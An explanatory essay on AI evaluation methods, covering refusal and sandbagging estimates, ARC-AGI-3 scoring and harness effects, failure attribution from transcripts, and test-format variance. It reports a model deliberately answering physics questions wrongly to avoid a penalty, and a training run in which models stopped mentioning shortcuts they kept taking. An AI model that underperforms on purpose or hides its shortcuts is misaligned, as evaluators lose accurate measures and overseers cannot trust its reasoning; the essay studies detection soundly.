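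Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 20 and refuses 30. It scores 50 percent on all the tasks and 71 percent on those it attempted. Depending on how many of the refused tasks it could complete, it may be able to do anywhere from 50 to 80 percent. The 71 percent is a poor estimate if the refused tasks are harder than the others. Developers can narrow the range by testing a version of the model trained to refuse less.

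Withheld effort is harder to detect because the agent appears to have tried. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer some physics questions wrongly because scoring too high on them would lead to a penalty.

An evaluator can look for withheld effort with a substitution test, giving an agent matched tasks with different stated purposes, such as product development and safety testing. If the tasks are equally hard, a lack of skill can't explain a consistent difference in scores. Equal scores are less informative, because the agent could be holding back in both cases.

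## ARC-AGI-3: one set of games, several interfaces

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based computer games that test whether an agent can learn something unfamiliar by trying it out. ARC Prize introduced them in March in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes them as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". In September, one model scored 62.7 percent on the games with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, so they are useful for studying how much of a low score comes from the interface.

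An agent sees each moment of a game as a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. A language model receives this grid as text. The agent replies with a single action, which can be a key press, an undo or a click on a cell. The keys do different things in different games. In ls20, the arrow keys move a block around a maze. The agent has to discover that moving the block onto a small symbol changes a shape at the edge of the screen, and that this shape has to match the one inside the goal.

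The games described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and they wait for the player to move, because the designers wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning rather than perception. About ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two testers finished every level on the first attempt. ARC Prize's statement that people score 100 percent refers to this rule. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48 percent on the public games.

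### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions an agent takes, and reasoning between actions costs nothing. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the median as the baseline. If five people needed 14, 17, 20, 26 and 41 actions, the baseline is 20. The score for the level is:

level score = (baseline actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

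| Agent's actions | Baseline / actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.15 |

ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the baseline, and an unfinished level scores zero.

Squaring magnifies small mistakes. On a level that takes the median person 20 actions, an agent that misreads one object, wastes 20 actions on it and then plays as well as that person loses three-quarters of the credit. Squaring also makes the total score ambiguous. A score of 25 percent could come from an agent that finished every level with twice the human number of actions, or from one that matched people in a quarter of the games and completed no levels in the rest.

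A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which the sixth level counts six times as much as the first. The paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. Its equation caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a score of 1.32, but its text gives a range of 0 to 115 percent. ARC Prize's current documentation squares the ratio first and then caps the score at 1.15.

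The difference can change an agent's score. Suppose an agent easily beats the baseline on the first five levels of a six-level game but takes 40 actions on the last, where the baseline is 20. Under the documented rule, it scores (15 × 1.15 + 6 × 0.25)/21, or 89 percent. The paper's equation would give it 102 percent, which a separate cap on each game reduces to 100.

The bonus for fast levels can also make up for a slow one. If the same agent took 25 actions on the last level, its game score would be 100 percent under either rule. A perfect total therefore doesn't quite mean that an agent matched the median person on every level, although ARC Prize interprets it that way in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

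The scoring rules have changed since the launch. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that until 14 April the baseline was the second-best player and the maximum score for a level was 1. ARC Prize estimates that the change raised scores by about half a point, as much as the best model scored in total at launch.

### What one solved game shows about the interface

The four models that ARC Prize tested for the launch scored between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. The paper argues that "frame content perception and API format are not limiting factors" in these scores. (The API is the connection through which the harness sends text to a model and receives its replies.)

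Outside researchers built harnesses while they had access to only three of the games, and ARC Prize then tested these harnesses on the other public games. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one from Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness. The designers reasoned that if the model can solve TR87 through the ordinary API, then neither the API nor the model's reading of the frames can be what limits its performance.

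The result supports the narrower conclusion that the interface gives Opus enough information to play TR87 with help. The interface may still have hurt Opus's performance, even on TR87. In a substitution test, a gain of 97 points would suggest that the harness had replaced a failing step. The Duke harness lets the model write Python code to search and transform the record of past frames. Code reads every cell exactly, so it may have replaced some of the model's perception as well as its memory.

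The zero on BP35 is even less informative, because it could have come from misreading the grid or from failing to work out the rules. BP35 is also harder for people. In ARC Prize's tests, only 2 of 14 people finished it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87. But at least 10 of those 14 completed six or more of BP35's nine levels, so its difficulty for people doesn't explain why Opus scored nothing. Misreading could well be a bigger problem on BP35 because its grid is more crowded. Software described in Banwait's *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* found 792 pairs of aligned objects in BP35's first frame, compared with 60 in TR87's.

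The designers also concluded that gains from special harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked from, so the 97.1 percent seems to be a counterexample. The designers' worry that a harness can do the agent's reasoning for it was better founded. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying human moves.

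### Remembering between moves

OpenAI found another problem with the official harness in July, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent on the 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for official tests. The harness kept the model's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. When the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. A full-size frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 frames.

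OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, *compaction*, summarises the older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI reports no score for either setting alone, so their effects can't be separated.

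ARC Prize adopted a similar arrangement when it tested OpenAI's next model in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. These are the scores on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
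|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

This comes close to a clean substitution test, because the Provider Adapter adds no information about the games and only preserves what the model has already worked out. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the higher scores. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. Most of the points it lost with the Standard harness were therefore due to lost context. Its near-perfect scores with the Provider Adapter show that it could read the grids and work out the rules.

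An evaluator would draw different conclusions about reasoning effort from the two harnesses. Raising effort from low to maximum increased the score by 45 points with the Standard harness, but by less than one point with the Provider Adapter. A model that has to work out the game afresh at every move probably benefits more from thinking longer.

Astra unexpectedly did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort on the Standard harness. Chance may partly explain this, since ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages. A model with no private reasoning may also do its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness can keep. Comparing the notes from the two runs could test this second explanation.

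### Choosing a harness to match the claim

ARC Prize now uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. It believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people. Human testers had the same information about each game as the models, but they could remember their thoughts between moves. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The Standard harness is a better test of whether a model can keep useful notes. Astra's notes were compact and precise, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state, but they evidently left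 out a lot that it needed.

In a third setup, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools.

Using the same interface for every model may still disadvantage some more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes it may hurt them more than models trained differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that scores without provider-specific settings make for fair comparisons. That is a good reason to rank models by these scores, but not to treat a Standard score as an estimate of how well a model learns games.

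Comparing scores from different harnesses makes progress look faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's best score on that harness was 62.7 percent, still 55 points above Sol's, so TNW's headline overstates the harness's role. Retained reasoning and compaction had raised Sol to only 38.3 percent on the public games, which also suggests that Astra played much better. But the public and semi-private sets aren't interchangeable. The paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

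Even two Standard scores may not be strictly comparable, because ARC Prize changed the prompt in June to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000.

In July, Claude Opus 5 led ARC-AGI-3 with 30.2 percent. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent. The list doesn't label the harness, but its 99.95 percent for GPT-6 matches Astra's best run with the Provider Adapter. Other recent models score far lower. Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7 percent on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Without a second score from a harness that preserves its reasoning, it is hard to say how much of that difference comes from playing badly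 and how much from losing its earlier reasoning.

### Wrong rules or misread grids?

Models before Astra failed often enough for ARC Prize to study their failures in detail. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays of the public games by these two models, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent on the semi-private set. AI coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

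The most common failure was identifying what an action did but not how it helped to win. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to recreate a target picture. Opus 4.7 identified the key that rotated the bucket by the fourth step and the one that poured the paint by the sixth, but it never combined the two. In ka59, it finished the first level in 37 actions while misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from the error. Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Breakout.

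These look like reasoning failures, since the models saw the effects and drew the wrong conclusions. But a model can notice that something rotated without having read the whole frame. Opus may have overlooked the target picture in cd82, and its recorded reasoning would not reliably show that.

The harness may also have caused some of the confusion. In ar25, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but kept returning to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on a theory, but a model that loses its reasoning after every move could behave the same way. OpenAI blamed the harness for much of the similar confusion it saw in GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5's reasoning also came from a separate test mode that prompted it to describe its thinking, so it is less direct evidence about the model's official score.

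Banwait argued in November that perception, not planning, governs failure on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the disagreement is over terminology, because Banwait's "perceptual misinduction" covers wrong beliefs about what an object *does* as well as what it is. Opus's theory about clicking in ka59 would therefore count as a perception failure. But learning what a click does is part of inferring the game's rules, so a mistake about it is better classed as a reasoning failure.

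### Banwait's experiments

The first experiment comes closest to isolating perception. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the opening level of ls20 with the frame presented in different forms. With raw numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, and with a picture and a description of the layout, it finished in 12. When it could also write code, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for people. The gap between numbers and pictures is large enough to take seriously, but Banwait ran each condition only once, on one easy level. It is also unclear why single runs produced ranges.

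In the next experiment, the model failed a harder level of ls20 with screenshots alone, then cleared it in six actions after receiving a briefing. Banwait concluded that its planning had been sound. Besides describing what was on the screen, the briefing explained the game's mechanics and what each object was for, which the player is supposed to discover. The result is evidence that the model could plan once it knew the rules, but it can't show whether the model had failed to see the objects or failed to work out what they did.

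The rubric experiment, in which scores rose from 3 to 25 out of 28, has the same problem. The rubric covers the opening frames of two games and gives points for identifying the goal, the winning plan, and visible things such as walls and gauges. Banwait graded the answers knowing which presentation each came from. The paper also attributes the lowest score to text that "named no agent, no goal and no gauge", which suggests that a presentation could earn points just by stating the answers.

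Two of the other presentations help separate the effects of the added information. One added computed geometry, such as which objects the player could reach and which shapes would fit inside others, and scored 15. Another, which added guesses about each object's role, scored 20. Geometry alone therefore accounts for 12 of the 22 points gained, and some of that geometry is information a player might have to work out by reasoning.

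The guesses were much less accurate on games that Banwait hadn't used in development. The software identified the player's own piece in 6 of 14 games and the gauge of remaining moves in 10 of 20. Banwait responded sensibly by labelling these outputs as guesses and giving the agent a one-action test for each. But with accuracy this low, the gain from 3 to 25 is unlikely to carry over to those games.

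Two full runs on the public games are more relevant, because they measure how well an agent plays. Both used the same open model, which received a picture and a text grid either way:

| | Without the briefing | With the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Levels cleared, of 183 | 143 | 138 |
| Actions relative to people, median on cleared levels | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Mean score (%) | 59.4 | 63.5 |
| Running time (hours) | 8.2 | 5.4 |

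When given an accurate description of the grid, the agent cleared slightly fewer levels, although it used fewer actions on those it did clear. If misreading the grid had caused most failures, the description should have helped it clear many more. The runs also differed in other settings and in length, and Banwait calls the comparison "suggestive only".

Banwait also attributes 72 percent of the points lost in the first run to perceptual misinduction. Of the 40.6 points lost, this share includes 9.2 on levels that the agent attempted and failed and 20.1 on later levels that it never reached. Getting stuck therefore lost the agent more points than playing inefficiently, but the calculation doesn't show why it got stuck. Banwait's evidence for the cause comes from the agent's reasoning, in which it changed its stated goal a median of eight times on levels where it stalled. It could just as easily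 have done so because it had trouble finding the rule.

Scores on the competition's hidden games don't settle the matter either. Banwait's system rose from 6.06 to 10.98 percent when it gained a lasting memory for goals and findings, then to 16.53 percent when Banwait added the full perception software. The last step also changed how the system managed its memory, so we can't credit all of the extra 5.6 points to perception. According to ARC Prize, the team that won the competition's first milestone prize attributed its gains partly to giving the model images as well as text, but found that hand-built tools made the model play worse.

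Banwait's software could support a better test because it lists measured facts separately from guesses about roles. An evaluator could give an agent either the measured facts alone or no extra description, and try each option with a harness that keeps the agent's reasoning and one that discards it. Running all four combinations several times on the same games would show how much the facts and the kept reasoning each help, and whether having one makes the other matter less. The test would need an agent that still fails many of the games, since Astra has almost no room to improve.

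## Assigning a failure to a step by reading transcripts

ARC Prize examined what models wrote and did to find out why they failed on ARC-AGI-3. Many evaluators work this way because every run already produces a transcript, so they don't need a new experiment. They aim to count how many failures came from misreadings, wrong rules and faults in the test. These counts depend heavily on choices the evaluators make before they start reading.

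### From transcripts to counts

Kirgis and colleagues call this work log analysis and propose four principles for it. Evaluators should decide which claim the analysis is meant to support, check that the logs contain everything the claim requires, validate the labels against human readers' judgments, and measure how the labels relate to success and failure.

How accurate the labels need to be depends on the claim they support. A researcher looking for agents that delete databases can check every flagged transcript by hand, so the main risk is missing a case. For a claim that misreading causes 40 percent of failures, false positives matter as much as missed cases.

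For the grid puzzles, the work could go like this:

1. Define the categories, such as misreading the grid, inferring the wrong rule, misapplying the right rule, losing the answer in the output, and a fault in the test.
2. Fix a rule for runs that contain several errors.
3. Draw runs at random, including some successes.
4. Have at least two people label the same runs independently.
5. Measure their agreement, rewrite the definitions that caused disputes, and try them on new runs.
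6. Repair the suspected fault in some of the runs and rerun them.

Faults in the test need a clear definition, because an agent often makes its own mistakes after a tool breaks. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) tells its AI judge to blame the broken tool "even if the agent also stumbled".

The successful runs serve as a comparison. If a model misreads something in half of them too, many of its misreadings are harmless. Kirgis and colleagues suggest calculating a risk ratio. A model that fails 60 percent of the runs in which it misreads something and 20 percent of the others has a ratio of 3. A high ratio doesn't prove that misreading causes the failures, since large grids may be harder both to read and to solve.

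### Faulty tasks in τ-bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, using runs from 13 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They scored each model by pass^5, the share of tasks it completes in all five attempts. An agent that succeeds at a task 80 percent of the time has only a 33 percent chance of five successes in a row (0.8⁵), so even a fault that appears in one run out of five sharply lowers the score.

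They started with tasks on which the agents succeeded less than 5 percent of the time and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. From these they wrote a rubric. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read failed runs alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50:

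| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | Nothing specifies which reservation to cancel |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. These averages imply that the agents passed only about 1.6 percent of the removed tasks.

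Dropping tasks that hardly any agent passes will always raise the average, so the evidence for the higher figure is the hand check. The 25 faults are specific enough to be convincing. But 40 percent is the score on the sound tasks only, and nobody knows how the agents would do on repaired versions of the others. The rubric also didn't cover successful runs, so the corrected score may still include undeserved passes on the deliberately impossible tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent can pass those tasks by doing nothing.

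In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. The transcripts also showed that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were similar.

### Measuring agreement

Two readers who label runs at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

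As with Scott's π, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. The counts that Kirgis and colleagues published for GPT-5 give this table:

| | GPT-5: faulty | GPT-5: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers: faulty | 23 | 2 | 25 |
| Researchers: sound | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

GPT-5's labels matched the researchers' on 36 of the 50 tasks, an agreement rate of 0.72. The researchers labeled half the tasks faulty and GPT-5 labeled 70 percent faulty, so by chance both labels would be "faulty" for 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 of the tasks and "sound" for 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and κ is (0.72 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.44.

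Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels agree with those of Kirgis and colleagues at a κ of 0.60. A team at Amazon had audited the same tasks by hand, and its labels agree with those of Kirgis and colleagues at a κ of 0.64. The two human teams still disagreed about nine tasks.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 40 tasks, as many as Sonnet and the researchers did, but the two models' kappa is only 0.54. Both models flagged most of the tasks, so they would have agreed more often by chance.

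A single number doesn't distinguish missed faults from false alarms. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks, a recall of 92 percent, but only 23 of its 35 flags were right, a precision of 66 percent. An evaluator who relied on its flags would have thrown out 12 sound tasks. Even these figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers had the models' labels when they did their own check.

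Agreeing on the exact step is harder. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled 536 failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a task. Their agreement on the main category was 0.62, measured with a version of κ for more than two readers. All three chose the same step in 74 percent of the runs, and at least two agreed in 96 percent.

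*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures and were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed. Discussion probably improves the labels, but evaluators should measure agreement before it starts, because it ends only when everyone agrees.

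### The earliest-error rule

When a run contains several errors, readers usually count only the earliest. Wang and colleagues did this in their tables for the grid puzzles. Because perception comes before reasoning, every run with both kinds of error is labeled a perception failure, and you can't tell from the labels how many runs had both.

Suppose readers label 80 of 100 failures as perception and 20 as reasoning. The evaluator then gives the system accurate descriptions of the grids, and only 30 of the 80 runs succeed. If the descriptions are perfect, the answer format causes no losses and luck plays no part, the failures break down like this:

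| What happened | Runs | Earliest error |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the grid but would otherwise have solved the puzzle | 30 | Perception |
| Misread the grid and would have failed at reasoning anyway | 50 | Perception |
| Read the grid correctly and reasoned badly | 20 | Reasoning |

Of the 100 failed runs, 80 contained a perception error, but 70 would have failed on reasoning even if perception had been correct. Labeling each run by its first error gives 80 perception failures, while a rule that gave priority to reasoning errors would report 70 reasoning failures and 30 perception failures. Eighty percent of the failures begin with a misreading, but better perception would fix only 30 percent of them.

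Researchers who study agents often use a stricter standard. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and they attribute the failure to the earliest decisive error. *CoLFA* (2026) and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) look for nearly the same kind of error. This standard sensibly ignores harmless slips, such as misreading a colour that is irrelevant to the puzzle's rule.

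It doesn't remove the bias, however. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, the actions after the corrected one are also "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". In the 50 runs with both problems, correcting the misreading and everything after it would produce a success, so the misreading counts as decisive. If the system had to continue by itself after the correction, fixing either problem alone would not make the run succeed.

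Readers can instead label every error they find, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several for each run. But they can't label a reasoning error that an earlier error kept the system from making. A system that misreads a grid may infer a sensible rule for its incorrect version of the grid, and the transcript won't show what it would have done with the real one.

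### Repairing the suspected step

Repairing the suspected step and rerunning the task can supply the missing evidence. *DoVer* (2025) tests each label by replaying the run up to the suspected step, editing that step, letting the agents continue and checking whether the result changes. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) describes a similar replay.

A rescued run doesn't prove that the label was right, because agents often get different results on the same task. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once. They also compared several ways of rescuing the 536 failures:

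| Method | Attempts | Failures rescued (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73 |
| Start again without any help | up to 3 | 6.90 |
| Intervene at a suspicious step, with advice about the problem | 1 | 20.15 |

The targeted repairs did much better than luck would explain. They differ from the random ones in both the choice of step and the advice, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed. A success can also be misleading, as it was in one of the plain reruns. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and the agents couldn't get the weather records. On the rerun they still had no records, but they answered 30 percent based on general historical patterns, and the grader accepted it.

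In the example with 100 failures, the evaluator should therefore also rerun the 80 misread puzzles without the descriptions. If the agent solves 6 of them, the descriptions account for about 24 of the 30 successes. A failed repair is weak evidence against a label, since the agent may ignore the correction or make another mistake later.

### Labels written by models

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether AI models could replace the expert readers. Their best methods, mostly using GPT-4o, identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of failures and the exact step in 14.2 percent. On the longest transcripts, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for the step fell to almost zero. All three methods still agreed with the experts about which agent caused the most failures. Overall counts can be roughly right even when many individual labels are wrong, but not if the errors favour one category, as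 when a judge calls every unclear case a reasoning failure.

Later methods are more accurate. In *FALAT*, Rafi and Kim (2026) trace how the steps depend on one another and check whether correcting a suspected step would have been enough to prevent the failure. On the same benchmark, they found the right step in 46.0 percent of runs by automatically generated systems and 29.1 percent of the harder runs by a hand-built system.

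High accuracy on such a benchmark can also come from clues that have nothing to do with the cause. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of an agent for text games, each with an error planted at one of 30 steps. As a side effect of the planting method, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped at the planted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning found the error in 310 of the 311 runs. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 didn't use this clue and found the error in 56 to 59 percent of runs. Small models trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7 percent, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

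Planted errors may also be a poor substitute for natural ones. On another benchmark, a simple classifier that saw only the words of one turn at a time scored 65.7 percent on planted errors, compared with 48.1 percent for GPT-4.1, but 20.0 percent on natural errors, compared with 54.5 percent for GPT-4.1. Some of this difference may come from the subject matter, because all the coding failures were planted. Even so, an evaluator using a model as a judge should test it on natural failures from the same benchmark. The test will somewhat understate the judge's accuracy, because picking a different but defensible step counts as wrong.

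Evaluators can save a lot of reading by having people review only the cases on which models disagree. For *ReCast* (2026), three models labelled 1,496 failed runs. They were unanimous on 766 and split two to one on 346, leaving 384 for manual review. But models can agree on a mistake. On τ-bench, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 both flagged 29 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues considered at least 6 of those sound. So people should also check a random sample of the unanimous labels.

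### Does written reasoning show the real cause?

Human readers and AI judges both rely on what the model wrote, which may omit whatever determined its answer. In the outline puzzle, a model might see a gap that isn't there but write only that the rule is to fill the largest outline. A reader would probably label this a reasoning failure.

Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common.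 Anyone who read only the written reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and did not produce a production model, so 36.4 percent isn't an estimate for any model in use. But even before the penalty took effect, the model did not mention one in nine of the shortcuts.

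The text a model writes is still useful evidence. If the model lists the cells of a grid and gets one wrong, it probably misread the grid. But a reader can learn little from the transcript about whether the model read the cells correctly if it never mentions them.

The wrong answer can sometimes help identify the failed step. An evaluator can apply the wrong rule "fill the largest outline" to the real grid, then apply the correct rule to a grid with one misread cell, and see which result matches the model's answer. If only one matches, that is evidence about the cause that doesn't depend on the model's account of its reasoning.

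## Measuring how much of a score comes from the method

Repairing a step or reading a transcript can explain a single failure. Evaluators can also look for the effects of a testing method across the scores of many models on many tests. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to do this, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

### Two capabilities, each tested in two formats

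Suppose evaluators give 60 models four tests. Two are meant to measure rule finding and two planning, and each capability has one multiple-choice test and one free-response test. The evaluators then calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. Here are two results they might get:

| Pair of tests | What the pair shares | If capability matters most | If format matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
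| Rule finding in both formats | Capability | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Planning in both formats | Capability | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Both capabilities in multiple choice | Format | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Both capabilities in free response | Format | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Multiple-choice rule finding, free-response planning | Neither | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Free-response rule finding, multiple-choice planning | Neither | 0.25 | 0.20 |

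If the tests measure two separate capabilities, the correlations in the top two rows should be high and exceed all the others. In the last column, a model's multiple-choice planning score predicts its multiple-choice rule-finding score much better than its free-response planning score. The rankings in that column mostly reflect something the multiple-choice tests have in common, such as a reward for eliminating options.

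If all six correlations were instead about 0.8, the formats would agree, but the evaluators would have no evidence that rule finding and planning are different capabilities. A low correlation between formats can also come from noise. If a short test correlates only 0.5 with a second version of itself, a correlation of 0.45 with the other format is nearly as high as could be expected.

### Real benchmarks in the same kind of table

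Existing benchmarks rarely fill such a table, because nobody designed them to test every capability in every format. Desai and colleagues therefore used regression to predict how strongly two benchmarks correlate from whether they share a concept and whether they share a scoring format. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept.

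Most of the format effect seems to come from AI judges. Multiple-choice tests and free-response tests scored by exact match did not separate cleanly, but judged tests mostly formed their own group. When the regression distinguished only between judged and other tests, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted a higher correlation. This evidence is weaker than a full table would give, because the regression can't reliably separate the judge's effect from the subject's if most of the judged tests are also about refusal.

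A multiple-choice test of refusal is more informative because it breaks that link. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of judged refusal tests. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in tests of social bias, where gender and race questions from the same benchmark gave more similar rankings than gender questions from two different benchmarks.

They also compared their rankings with those from HELM, an older collection of results that used example questions in its prompts. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but 0.25 on four that required free responses to match a label exactly. This is probably because HELM's examples showed the models how to format their answers. These figures are very rough because only three models appeared in both collections.

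### Splitting the variance

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much each part of a test contributes to the differences in scores. It measures those differences as variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose many models take a test in several formats, and an evaluator finds:

| Source of variance | Amount |
|---|---|
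| Models: some do better than others in every format | 60 |
| Model-by-format interaction: some models do better in particular formats | 25 |
| Residual: everything else, including luck | 15 |

For ranking the models, reliability is the share of variance that comes from stable differences between them. If each model's score is an average over n formats:

reliability = 60 / (60 + 25/n + 15/n)

With one format, reliability is 60/100, or 0.60. With four formats, the 40 points of unwanted variance shrink to 10, and reliability rises to 60/70, or about 0.86.

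This calculation assumes that the residual also averages out. It may not if the evaluator uses the same puzzles in all four formats, because a model that happens to have learned those puzzles will score higher in every format. If none of the residual averaged out, reliability would be 60/81.25, or 0.74.

Repeating the test in a single format helps much less. Four runs could reduce the residual from 15 to 3.75, but the interaction would stay at 25, so reliability would rise only to 0.68. No number of runs could raise it above 60/85, or 0.71.

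### Equal losses and changed rankings

A format can lower every model's score by the same amount, which statisticians call a *main effect*, or it can affect some models more than others, which is an *interaction*. Suppose two systems lose an average of 15 points when an evaluator removes the options:

| | Multiple choice (%) | Free response, equal losses (%) | Free response, unequal losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
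| System K | 80 | 65 | 60 |
| System L | 74 | 59 | 64 |

Both systems lose the same number of points, so K is still six points ahead and the evaluator can still conclude that K is better. But the claim that K can solve 80 percent of such problems is doubtful, and so is any comparison with people who took the test in another format. A company that requires a score of 70 percent before using a system would accept K in one format and reject it in the other.

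Unequal losses also cast doubt on the ranking. An evaluator who reports only the average loss would miss the difference, because the average is 15 points in both cases.

The reliability formula above leaves out the main effect of format because that effect doesn't change rankings. An evaluator making a claim about the level of a score has to include it. If the variance in difficulty between formats is 20, reliability for such claims is 60/120, or 0.50, with one format and 60/75, or 0.80, with four.

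Small changes to MMLU, the exam benchmark, have affected both scores and rankings. In one experiment in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), replacing the option letters with other symbols lowered every model's accuracy. Reordering the options moved models by up to eight places in the ranking.

### How much variance comes from hidden choices

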